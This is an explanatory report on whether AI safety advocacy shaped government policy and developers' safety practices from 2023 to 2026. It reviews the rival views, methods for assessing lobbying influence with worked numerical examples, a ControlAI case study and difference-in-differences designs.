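# Has the AI safety movement's influence on policy helped or hindered the spread of safety practices?

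## What is the dispute about, and who holds which view?

The AI safety movement is a loose network of people who argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause severe harm, up to human extinction, and who want companies and governments to act before it does. For years the argument was discussed mainly among academics, philanthropists and a few technology firms. Governments took it up in 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had brought the technology to the general public. That November, the United Kingdom held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the British and American governments announced public institutes to test the most capable AI models.

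Some people who followed these events credit AI safety advocacy with most of the protections that now exist, while others doubt that it changed much or believe that it did damage. A person's view of AI's dangers does not reliably predict their view of the advocacy, and one of the harsher judgements comes from someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously.

### Who belongs to the safety movement

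The AI safety movement, as the term is used here, consists of the researchers, funders, campaign groups and officials who press for action against severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It has no formal membership. The law professor Kevin Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, compared belonging to it to being a progressive or a conservative, since a person belongs by sharing certain concerns. Many members came to those concerns through effective altruism, a movement that began at Oxford as an attempt to bring rational methods to philanthropy and later turned to threats to humanity's long-term survival. Frazier excludes the larger group of people who expect AI to have some vague bad effect, but he includes people who fear only that AI will worsen existing social or political problems, whom this report does not count.

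In practice, it is not always clear who belongs to the movement. The safety researcher Greenblatt, in *Ryan Greenblatt's quick takes*, suggested that people who want to reduce catastrophic risk consider policy jobs at Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Fairplay. Fairplay campaigns to protect children, so it can be an ally on a particular bill without belonging to the movement. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch also wants AI regulated, but it rejects the movement's priorities outright and is clearly not part of it.

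Employees of AI companies are harder to classify. Frazier thinks that several people who build AI systems probably qualify as members of the movement, which complicates any attempt to assign credit. When a company adopts a safety policy, a member of the movement on its staff may have drafted it without any government involvement.

### Safety practices and how they spread

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety practice is something such a company does to find or reduce risk. For example, before the company releases a model, its testers may try to get the model to help make a biological weapon, then record how far it gets.

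A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The first version defined a series of danger levels and committed the company to stronger security and stricter safeguards as its models reached higher levels. A framework is a promise, and a company can make one without following the practices it describes, or follow those practices without publishing a framework.

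The early policies also differed considerably in quality. Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* ranked Anthropic's and OpenAI's best, DeepMind's much worse and Meta's worse still. The post still called the risk from existing AI systems unacceptable and argued for halting progress, though it conceded that writing such policies helps companies to acknowledge the risks. It also criticised the government's list of topics for omitting independent risk assessment and contingency planning.

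Diffusion is the spread of a practice from the developers that first adopt it to others. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, so written frameworks have diffused. Diffusion in daily work would require that staff at each company run the tests and that a bad result can delay a launch.

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the advocacy or the policy. Nobody can observe it, and most of the disagreement over credit comes from different guesses about it. For example, Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before the AI summit in Seoul. Without the safety movement and the summit, the company might have published nothing, or it might have published much the same document, since two competitors already had one and large customers want evidence that a product is reliable.

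### The causal chain

People who say that policy advocacy has made AI safer are claiming, often implicitly, that advocacy changed a government decision, that the decision changed what developers do, and that the changed practice reduced harm. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* describes two ways advocates can influence government decisions. They can go to decision-makers directly, on the assumption that better information would make them care more, or they can raise public concern so that the public puts pressure on decision-makers.

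A claim that the movement succeeded can be wrong at any step between campaigning and reduced harm. Suppose campaigners ask for a public testing institute and the government founds one. Ministers may have intended to do so anyway, in which case the campaign changed at most the date. If the campaign did bring about the institute, developers may submit only models they have already tested to the same standard. Even if testing does become stricter, harm may not fall, because the tests may miss the dangerous ability, the company may release the model anyway, or the danger may have been slight from the start.

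A person can find every step in such a chain likely and still have reason to doubt the conclusion. For example, if someone gives each of the three links a probability of 0.7, assuming the links before it held, they should give the whole chain a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

People tend to conflate three questions in this dispute. The first is whether advocates influenced government decisions. The second is whether the policy worked, meaning whether it changed what developers do and reduced harm, which doesn't depend on who wrote it. The third is whether the effort did more good than harm overall, including side effects such as opponents organising in response or a restriction injuring people it was never aimed at. An advocate who shows that lobbying produced a safety institute has answered only the first question, and a critic who shows that a law is useless has not shown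 that advocates lacked the power to pass it. A policy could even work as intended and the movement still regret it, if the fight over it did more harm than the policy did good.

### The positions

Luke Muehlhauser works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, posted under his forum name, he listed what he regarded as most of the concrete progress on worst-case risks: the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, companies' safety frameworks, American export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and some lines of technical research. He credited these to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes for years". He thought public argument may be necessary but is far from sufficient, though he also named the lack of political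 will as the greatest barrier to action.

Muehlhauser was right to qualify his list with "arguably". Nearly everything on it is an institution, a document or a rule, and calling these progress assumes that they go on to change what companies do. Muehlhauser, whose team recommends grants for this sort of work, did not argue for that assumption in the post. The praise that the Bletchley summit drew from outside the movement also leaves open whether it changed what companies do. TIME quoted one admirer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and saw the summit as a "major diplomatic achievement", while other commentators criticised the organisers for leaving out civil society.

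One commenter who replied to Muehlhauser guessed that the efforts on his list had, taken together, done more harm than good, and said plainly that the guess was not a confident one. The argument goes item by item:

- The export controls now look like one of the drivers of an arms race between the United States and China.
- The companies' safety frameworks are largely ineffectual, and they delayed regulation that does not depend on the companies to supervise themselves.
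- The EU AI Act seems very bad overall, although the effect of the advocates' marginal help with the drafting is much harder to estimate.
- President Biden's executive order of 2023, which Muehlhauser had left out, did a lot of good but tied the risk of extinction to politically divisive short-term issues, and so helped to polarise opinion. The commenter expected the movement to regret the order on balance, and felt least sure of this item.

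The commenter agreed with Muehlhauser that political will is the scarce resource and that somebody has to do the unglamorous work of implementation. But the commenter argued that political will depends on officials and the public believing that AI poses an existential risk, and that this belief has to come from open argument. Advocates who press ahead in private without that belief often cannot state their real motives, so they attach their cause to whatever issue is already popular. This becomes a liability when another party takes power, as the Republicans did in 2025.

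The commenter offered judgements rather than measurements, and granted that it is very hard to tell. A bad policy counts against the advocates only to the extent that they made it worse or more likely. The commenter allowed for this with the EU AI Act but not with the export controls, which American officials had military reasons to impose whatever the safety movement thought. The argument assumes that advocates had influence, since they could hardly have caused harm without it.

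Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, doubts more generally that anyone can know whether the net effect is positive or negative. In remarks that appear in *Quotes*, a collection on how safety work can backfire, he said that the considerations about AI point in too many opposing directions. He worries about AI systems taking over the world and also about the wrong people doing so, and reducing one risk can increase the other. He added that a safety advocate might do net harm just by talking to the wrong person at the wrong time and annoying them.

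Frazier questioned the size of the movement's effect. He accepted that it had shaped public debate, and saw its influence in a roadmap for AI policy from a bipartisan group of senators, which included a section on guarding against AI risks. But the open letter calling for a moratorium on AI development won headlines and "ultimately did nothing to slow AI's momentum". As far as he could see, regulation had not much altered the companies' long-term ambitions either: in April 2024 the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release models able to reason and plan. However, this evidence is about the speed of AI development, and a company can keep its ambitions and still test its products more carefully. Frazier's article also came early, on 22 May 2024, during the Seoul summit at which sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks.

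Free-market critics think the AI safety movement had a large and harmful influence on policy. Keegan McBride, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, made this case in *The Threat of “AI Safety” to American AI Leadership*, published in The National Interest. He argued that a small, well-financed lobby had persuaded governments to create the safety institutes and had influenced the executive order through a sympathetic think tank, aiming to centralise control over AI. He thought the fears behind these measures lacked evidence, citing research that found worries about AI misinformation overblown and AI-assisted bioweapons unlikely. He also saw no empirical support for the fear of mass job losses. He argued that the lobby had begun to slow AI's development and its spread through the economy, which would give America's adversaries an opening.

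McBride and Muehlhauser largely agree that advocates had influence, but disagree about whether to credit or blame them for the results. McBride and Frazier disagree on the facts. McBride believes that the movement had started to slow AI down, but gave no measure of the slowdown, and Frazier saw no sign of one.

Other critics share McBride's suspicion of the movement's money but draw a different lesson from it. AlgorithmWatch argues that ideas about superintelligence attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions, and that taking this speculative technology as a given constrains every other policy choice. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), the group's head of journalism, compared AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to respond to awkward science by asking for more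 research. He argued that the AI industry defends itself quite differently, by flooding public debate with potential future risks. In his view, talk of catastrophe protects the companies, whereas McBride thinks it restricts them. Both could be right about different policies, but they are unlikely to both be right about the same one.

### Main AI policies, 2023 to December 2026

- **July 2023:** Seven American AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
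- **October 2023:** The US Commerce Department tightened its 2022 controls on exports of advanced chips to China.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signed an executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
- **November 2023:** Governments including those of the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks.
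- **August 2024:** The EU AI Act entered into force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
- **November 2024:** The international network of AI safety institutes held its first meeting, in San Francisco.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revoked Biden's executive order.
- **February 2025:** The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.
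- **July 2025:** The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **July 2025:** The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- **September 2025:** Newsom signed SB 53, which obliges large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- **December 2025:** Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws.
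- **December 2025:** Governor Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act on frontier models.
- **February 2026:** India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.
- **July 2026:** An EU amending law postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.
- **September 2026:** Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.
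- **December 2026 (scheduled):** The same EU amending law's bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material begin to apply.

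## How can anyone tell whether advocates caused a policy?

Governments adopted several of these policies after safety advocates asked for something similar. The advocates may have persuaded them, but ChatGPT may also have alarmed both officials and advocates, in which case the officials might have acted without the advocates. Political scientists have long faced the same problem when studying farm lobbies, oil companies and environmental groups. They have several methods for approaching it, and each tends to produce a different kind of error.

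### Three measures of influence

Andreas Dür's *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (2008) reviews how researchers had tried to measure interest groups' influence in Brussels. He defines influence as an actor's ability to shape a decision in line with what that actor wants. It is hard to observe, partly because groups can exert it in many ways. They can lobby officials, campaign in public or help to choose who holds office, and large companies can sway a government simply because it wants their investment. A group that appears to have lost may have prevented something worse. A group may also have exerted its influence early, while officials were still deciding what to propose, so that nobody sees it lobbying later.

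The most common method is process tracing, in which a researcher follows one decision step by step. The researcher asks what an advocacy group wanted, whom it reached, how those people responded and whether the result matched the request. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of company heads. She argued that the group helped bring about the Single European Act, the treaty behind Europe's single market. Her evidence was its access to leaders, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

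Process tracing tends to underestimate influence. Private lobbying leaves few records, and a researcher who finds no evidence of a step in the causal chain may conclude that it didn't happen. Interviews do not reliably supply the missing evidence, because lobbyists like to claim credit and officials like to say that nobody swayed them. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lot of influence. One study found that an oil companies' forum had avoided a European compensation fund for oil spills, which it strongly opposed, but judged the forum not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. Dür replied that a group that achieves its aims should count as highly influential, though this assumes that its lobbying caused its success.

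Another approach is to ask participants or well-informed observers who mattered. This is relatively easy and can capture every channel at once, but it measures a group's reputation for influence. A group may exaggerate its influence to impress its members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. When Dür and a colleague studied European trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence. McBride and AlgorithmWatch disagree about AI in much the same way. Muehlhauser's list of achievements is also evidence of this type. He is well placed to know what happened but, as a grantmaker, has a stake in the answer.

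The remaining method compares the outcome with what each group wanted, and treats a close match as a sign of influence. It can detect influence that left no trace, and researchers can apply it to many decisions at once. But it tends to overestimate influence, because it credits a group even when the outcome the group wanted would have happened anyway.

However, this method can also understate the influence of groups with extreme aims. Suppose a scale of AI regulation runs from 0, no rules, to 100, a complete halt to development. Campaigners want 90, companies want 10, and the government settles on 30. The companies look like the winners, since the result is 20 points from their position and 60 from the campaigners'. But if the government would have chosen 15 without the campaign, the campaigners doubled the strictness of the rules. A study of the 1992 climate treaty assigned the United States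 much less influence than the European Union or Japan, and Dür suspected an error like this.

How successful lobbyists appear can depend on which proposals a study examines. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups, though it could protect its interests when few groups were in conflict or when the European Parliament had a limited role. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, disputed the finding in *Flawed methodology and assumptions behind claim that business is losing Brussels lobby* (2015). The study covered 70 proposals that the European Commission had introduced between 2008 and 2010. Dür had warned in 2008 that a sample of published proposals leaves out those that lobbyists stopped before publication. If companies are especially good at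 stopping proposals that early, the study understated their success. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially*, by Bernhagen and colleagues, also showed that different measures of success can lead to different findings.

An American project that followed 98 policy issues found that a group's financial resources only weakly predicted whether it got its way. The money that both McBride and AlgorithmWatch stress is therefore weak evidence of influence.

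Dür recommended combining methods, since process tracing tends to underestimate influence and comparisons of outcomes tend to overestimate it. The case for influence is fairly strong if both methods find it, but there is no rule for deciding which to believe if they disagree.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Researchers who trace a process need to know how much each piece of evidence is worth. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sets out four tests, which differ in what it means to pass or fail them. Suppose that a campaign claims to have persuaded a government to found an AI testing institute:

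- **Straw in the wind:** The campaigners met the responsible minister a month before the announcement. This makes their claim slightly more likely, but ministers meet many people. If there was no meeting, the claim becomes slightly less likely.
- **Hoop:** The campaigners proposed the institute before the government decided to create it. If cabinet papers show that the decision came first, the claim fails. If the proposal came first, the claim survives, but so do the claims of everyone else who asked early.
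- **Smoking gun:** The institute's founding document repeats an odd passage from the campaigners' unpublished draft. This is hard to explain unless officials used the draft. If the passage is missing, little follows, because officials usually rewrite what outsiders send them.
- **Doubly decisive:** The government keeps a full and honest log of the reasons for its decisions. If the entry for the institute names the campaigners' briefing and rejects the other explanations, that settles the matter in their favour. If it gives some other reason, that settles it against them.

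Governments rarely leave behind evidence as good as that log. Collier also warns against applying the categories rigidly, since the same fact can be a weak or a strong test depending on what the researcher already knows. A meeting with a minister who sees campaigners every week is weak evidence that they influenced a policy. It would be much stronger evidence if the minister had refused all such meetings for the previous year and changed the policy the day after this one.

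Collier wrote in a 2019 addendum that rival explanations can both be true. A minister might found an institute because campaigners had frightened her and also because she hoped it would attract AI companies to the country. Proof of her commercial motive would then not be evidence against the campaigners' influence.

3ie (2019), an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, recommends looking for evidence with certainty and uniqueness when many groups have lobbied for the same thing. Evidence with certainty would almost surely exist if the claim being tested were true, as in a hoop test. Evidence with uniqueness would be unlikely to exist if the claim were false, as with a smoking gun.

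Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes these ideas precise. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that someone gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that advocacy was necessary for the institute, meaning that the government would not have founded it otherwise. A retired official then says that ministers had dropped the idea until advocates revived it. Such testimony is 60% likely to turn up if advocacy was necessary and 10% likely if it was not, since officials sometimes misremember or flatter their friends. The new probability is:

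(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

Now suppose that, instead of hearing from the official, the person checks whether the advocates made their proposal before the government decided. The claim would pass this hoop test 95% of the time if it is true and 60% of the time if it is false. It therefore fails 5% of the time if true and 40% of the time if false. If it does fail, the probability becomes:

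(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.015 / 0.295 ≈ 0.05

Had the claim passed, the probability would have risen only to about 0.40.

The estimate depends heavily on the starting probability. The official's testimony would move someone who began at 0.1 to 0.40 and someone who began at 0.6 to 0.90, so two honest people can hear the same story and still disagree. The estimate also depends on how likely officials are to tell such stories when advocacy was not necessary. If that likelihood is 30%, the estimate falls from 0.72 to 0.46. The likelihood has to be a judgement, because nobody has a large set of AI policies with known causes from which to estimate it.

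Readers can also easily count the same evidence twice. Suppose two newspapers report the official's story. A reader who treated the articles as independent evidence would raise their probability from 0.3 to 0.94, even though the second article only repeats the first. This is a danger in AI policy because many accounts of who persuaded whom may come from a few insiders.

### Building an explanation and ruling out its rivals

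Each of the four tests applies to a single piece of evidence. Contribution analysis combines the pieces into a whole case. According to Itad's *Contribution analysis and Bayesian Updating* (2019), John Mayne developed the method to assess Canadian public programmes, and it is meant to show that a contribution is probable. It suits cases where nobody can run an experiment.

Mayne described the method in *Contribution Analysis*, a short guide from ILAC, an agricultural research initiative. An evaluator can infer that a programme contributed to a result if four conditions are met. First, there must be a plausible account of how the programme would lead to the result, called a theory of change. Second, the programme must have carried out its activities. Third, there must be evidence that the steps expected in the theory happened. Fourth, the evaluator must have assessed the other influences and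 either shown that they did not matter much or recognised their contribution.

The evaluator chooses a question, writes down the theory and its assumptions, and gathers existing evidence. The evaluator then looks for the weakest link in the resulting story, collects more evidence on it and revises the story, repeating these steps as needed. For an AI testing institute, the theory would be the chain from campaigning to reduced harm described earlier, along with the assumption behind each link, such as that ministers follow their officials' advice.

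Mayne allows analyses of different depths. If a vaccination programme delivers its vaccinations, the evaluator can assume that people became immune, because earlier programmes have established that link. An evaluator of AI advocacy can't make a similar assumption after confirming that a campaign delivered a hundred briefings, because nobody has established how often a briefing about AI leads to a law.

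An evaluator who uses this method starts from the campaign's own theory, and so may notice only the evidence that fits it. Michael Scriven, a philosopher and evaluation theorist, proposed a method that starts from the result and considers every possible cause. *General Elimination Methodology*, a guide from TASO, a British research centre on higher education, describes the steps. The evaluator lists the possible causes, writes down the traces each would leave, and checks which traces are present.

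A government might have created an AI institute because of the safety campaign, public alarm about ChatGPT, requests from companies that preferred voluntary testing to a law, or a wish to keep up with another government. If it wanted to keep up, officials' papers should refer to the other government, and the decision should come after that government's announcement. If companies were the cause, the institute's final design should match their requests more closely than it matches the campaigners' requests.

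Elimination works well when there are few possible causes. The EPA, the American environmental regulator, gives the example of an acidic lake. Once scientists have ruled out mine drainage, natural sulphate and acids from living things, the cause must be acid from the atmosphere. The agency also warns that the list of possible causes may be incomplete and the tests ambiguous. Both problems are worse in politics. A researcher may overlook a minister's private conversation with a relative, and usually can't narrow the list to one cause because several were present and may have acted together.

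### When the policy would have happened anyway

Even complete evidence about what happened might not settle how much the advocates mattered. In *A Summative Evaluation of RCT Methodology*, Scriven (2008) gives the example of a baseball player who makes an easy catch while a teammate stands behind him, ready to catch the ball if he misses. Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that one thing caused the effect but something else would have produced it if that cause had been absent.

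A campaign can be in the position of that player. Suppose it persuades a minister on Monday, when an adviser would have persuaded her on Friday. The campaign caused her decision, and process tracing would rightly find evidence of that. But the campaign was not necessary for the decision, and necessity was the claim in the numerical example above. The campaign should claim credit for getting the decision made four days earlier, which often matters in politics, but not for the policy itself. Scriven points out that a backup cause can sometimes produce the same effect at the same moment, in which case the campaign would not have changed even the date.

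When several groups push for a policy, their separate effects also don't add up to their combined effect. Suppose two campaigns each did enough to persuade the minister. The policy would have failed only if both had been absent, so neither made a difference individually. If the minister instead needed both campaigns' support to act, each can truthfully say that the policy depended on it, and a donor who adds up their claims will count one policy twice.

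The right comparison depends on whose influence is in question. To judge whether the safety movement affected policy, we can ask what would have happened without the whole movement. A donor choosing between organisations needs to know who would have done one organisation's work if it had not existed. If there was an 80% chance that another group would have won the same policy, the organisation deserves credit for about a fifth of the policy's value, plus something for any time saved. It may deserve a little more, since the other group would have had to neglect other work.

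An organisation is usually easier to replace than a movement. If one AI safety group had not briefed a minister, another might have done so and said much the same. Without the movement, other people would probably still have lobbied about AI, but they might have cared more about jobs, copyright or children and asked for different laws. Comparing countries can help estimate how likely this outcome was.

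### Judging advocates over the long run

Some political scientists think this degree of uncertainty makes it pointless to evaluate individual campaigns. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued this in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They compared two American campaigns, each backed by years of work and a great deal of money. Health care reform passed in 2010, while a bill to cap carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might have been mainly luck. If so, an evaluator would learn little by copying the winners' tactics.

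They advised funders to judge organisations over many years instead. A good advocacy organisation has what they call strategic capacity: it notices political changes early, understands its opponents and adapts. They also advised funders to support a range of efforts, expect many to fail, judge the results as a whole, and keep tracking policies after they are adopted. Airline deregulation lasted despite strong opposition, whereas the American tax reform of 1986 unravelled over the following years. On that view, anyone who credits advocates with President Biden's executive order should also check which of its effects lasted after it was revoked fifteen months later.

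In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles illustrated the role of luck by comparing politics to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, played by someone who hopes the gun will fire. Advocates can make sure that a bullet is loaded, but mostly they wait for the right chamber. He said this is why people "almost always overinterpret moments of political success".

Practising evaluators replied in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that their field has more to offer than randomised trials. They help clients state how they expect change to happen, then return later to see which assumptions were wrong. The reply seems fair, and the method is close to what Mayne recommends.

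The long-run approach also relies heavily on the judgement of insiders. Teles and Schmitt acknowledged that advocates have strong incentives to overstate their own importance, and that leaders with close personal ties tend to judge one another too generously. The AI safety movement is small and closely connected, so it may be difficult to find an assessor who is both well informed and independent. Knowing that an organisation is capable helps a donor decide whether to fund it, but does not show whether it caused any particular law.

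### ControlAI in the British parliament

ControlAI campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. In December 2024 its staff began contacting British politicians, most of whom they had never met, to offer briefings on the risk of extinction. They asked each politician to sign a statement that superintelligent AI would threaten national and global security and that Britain should introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

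In 2026 lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's results with those of eight other British campaigns. Both writers belong to the Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They declared this conflict of interest, let ControlAI comment on a draft, and published their work openly so that others could criticise it. Their figures on ControlAI came from its 2025 impact report, its website and its staff.

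By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. The assessors chose the other campaigns for their variety, and describe all of them as well known and relatively successful:

| Campaign | Cause | Support won | Period | Staff working on parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Regulation of powerful AI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 1–2 |
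| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 3–5 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Environmental principles | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposition to net zero policies | About 50 signatories | About 3 years | 0.5–2, informal |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | 1–3 |
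| Greenpeace Climate Vote | Climate | 223,737 voters' pledges | About 12 months | Unknown |
| Results UK | International development | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | Binding climate law | 412 MPs' signatures on a motion | 3.5 years | 10–20 |

From these figures the assessors calculated that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 per staff member working on parliament. They concluded that it was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in the group. They also argued that it had started without insider founders, existing contacts, public support or celebrity backers, while every other campaign had at least one such advantage.

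The figures support a weaker conclusion. ControlAI's total includes 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The other 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so ControlAI recruited about 35 MPs a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge. Counting both Houses, it recruited about 70 members a year, well ahead of Zero Hour's 45. Per member of staff, however, ControlAI recruited 23 a year and Zero Hour between 22 and 45, depending on whether one or two people did the work. Zero Hour also had help from volunteers and constituents, so neither campaign was clearly more efficient.

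The campaigns also asked MPs for different things. An MP risks almost nothing by signing a parliamentary motion, and the assessors rated ControlAI's request as more demanding. However, part of ControlAI's statement calls on Britain to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation", and an MP takes little risk by asking a government to keep its promise. The statement also opens by citing Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies, who had already warned of extinction. ControlAI may have started without contacts, but it could rely on the authority of people whom politicians had heard of.

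The assessors compared ControlAI's work with industry lobbying by counting ministers' meetings on AI between late 2024 and late 2025. They found at least 530 with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. They acknowledge that ControlAI's campaign was aimed mostly at ordinary members of parliament, not ministers. The number of meetings also doesn't show how much influence the companies gained.

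ControlAI reported that about half of the lawmakers it briefed went on to support the campaign. The assessors put the rate at 48.5%, excluding politicians who already agreed before the meeting. This is decent evidence that the briefings produced signatures, but weaker evidence that they changed minds, because politicians who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more open to the idea than those who decline. The assessors admit that some might have come to similar views without ControlAI. They still think ControlAI was clearly the major contributor, because legislators had spoken out this strongly only in Britain. But Britain had also hosted the Bletchley summit, which may have made its politicians unusually receptive.

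The assessors say that signatures are not policy impact. One sceptic, in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, picked five MPs at random from the signatories and searched the web for what they had said about AI. One had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the search found either nothing or remarks on subjects such as deepfakes and the effect of data centres on the climate. Five is a small sample and a web search misses private work, but the result suggests that many signatories do not treat the issue as a priority.

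The assessors cite the Big Ask as a campaign that turned signatures into law, the Climate Change Act of 2008. That causal claim itself needs testing. The Big Ask also had about 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than a hundred organisations. The assessors still call further funding for ControlAI among the most cost-effective options for people worried about extinction. Their comparison cannot support that recommendation, because they counted staff rather than money and did not estimate how much a signature raises the chance of a law.

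Their best evidence of an effect beyond signatures is an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with ControlAI's input and tabled it with MPs from several parties on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and would require a report that considers superintelligent AI as a possible cause of such an emergency. Independent confirmation of ControlAI's input would come close to proving that the campaign shaped the amendment's text. It would not show that the campaign had changed British policy, because the House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when the assessors published.

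## How can anyone estimate what would have happened without them?

Researchers use process tracing to look for evidence within a single decision. They can also estimate the counterfactual from what happened in companies, states or countries that lacked the policy or the advocates. This estimate is more reliable when the groups being compared are similar, but close matches are rare in AI policy.

### Comparing developers with and without a law

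A common design is difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups changed over the same period. Suppose a law on safety testing covers some AI developers and not others, and an assessor scores every developer's safety practices from 0 to 100. These scores are invented:

| Developers | Average before the law | Average after the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | 40 | 65 | +25 |
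| Uncovered | 35 | 50 | +15 |

The estimated effect of the law is the difference between the two changes:

(65 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 25 − 15 = 10 points

The covered firms' 25-point gain overstates the law's effect because firms without the law were improving too. The 15-point gap in final scores also overstates it, because the covered firms started 5 points ahead.

The subtraction gives the right answer only under three assumptions, which *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) sets out for the basic design. The first is parallel trends: without the law, both groups would have improved by the same amount. The groups may start at different levels, so the design still works under some forms of selection. But if the covered firms were richer and would have gained 20 points anyway, the law added only 5. The second is that nobody changed their behaviour in anticipation of the law.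 The third is that the law did not affect the uncovered firms.

Spillover can make a law look less effective than it is. Suppose that 8 of the uncovered firms' 15 points came from copying what the law required of their competitors. Without the law, the uncovered firms would have gained only 7 points, so the true effect on the covered firms is 25 − 7 = 18 points. The simple estimate of 10 misses almost half of that effect, as well as the 8 points the law added at firms it did not cover.

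When no existing group makes a good comparison, researchers can build one by blending several, a method called synthetic control. Suppose a country passes a testing law when its developers' average score is 40. Two countries without such a law, A and B, average 30 and 60. A blend of two-thirds A and one-third B also scores 40. If A and B later reach 39 and 66, the blend reaches 48. If the country with the law has reached 60 by then, the estimated effect is 12 points. In practice, researchers choose weights that make the blend track the country over many years before the law, because a match at one date could be a coincidence.

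### Why AI developers are hard to compare

Few companies train frontier models, so an unrelated change at one of them can distort the estimate. Suppose there are three firms the law doesn't cover, and one of them gains 15 extra points because it happened to hire an excellent head of security. That raises the average for uncovered firms by 5 points and lowers the law's estimated effect by the same amount. With three hundred uncovered firms, the same hire would raise the average by only 0.05 points. Blending doesn't help much, since there are so few firms or countries to blend.

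Laws are also likely to have large effects outside the places that pass them. A developer that must test its models for one government may find it simplest to run the same tests on everything it sells, so a law in California or the EU can change what customers get in Japan. Comparing the company's products in places with and without the law would then show no effect, even if the law had caused all the testing.

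Statistical methods can separate a policy's direct effect from its spillover, but they need a suitable comparison group. *Three's a crowd* (2026) describes one approach, which uses firms that the policy doesn't reach even indirectly. Comparing covered firms with similar untouched firms gives the direct effect, and comparing exposed firms with unexposed ones gives the spillover. Both comparisons require parallel trends. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) allows trends to vary with how exposed a firm is, but it needs firms that never adopt the policy at each relevant level of exposure. With so few frontier developers, some levels may have no such firm. A company that sells nothing abroad might be a candidate, but it probably differs from the rest in many other ways.

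Developers also have plenty of warning before a law takes effect. Suppose the covered firms scored 34 when the legislature passed the law and 40 when it took effect, entirely because they were preparing for it, while the uncovered firms stayed at 35. A researcher who starts measuring on the day the law takes effect still finds an effect of 10 points, but the true effect is 16. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the shortfall equals the anticipation effect, provided the two groups would have moved in parallel if the legislature had not passed the law.

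One remedy is to start measuring before anyone expected the law. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in 2021, so measurement would have to start before the safety frameworks of 2023 existed, when there was much less to measure. An earlier start also gives unrelated events more time to affect the comparison. If the covered firms pull ahead of others before a law takes effect, they may be preparing for it or may have been improving faster all along. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) offers a method that gives a range of answers in such cases, but the researcher must first assume how large the effect of anticipation could have been.

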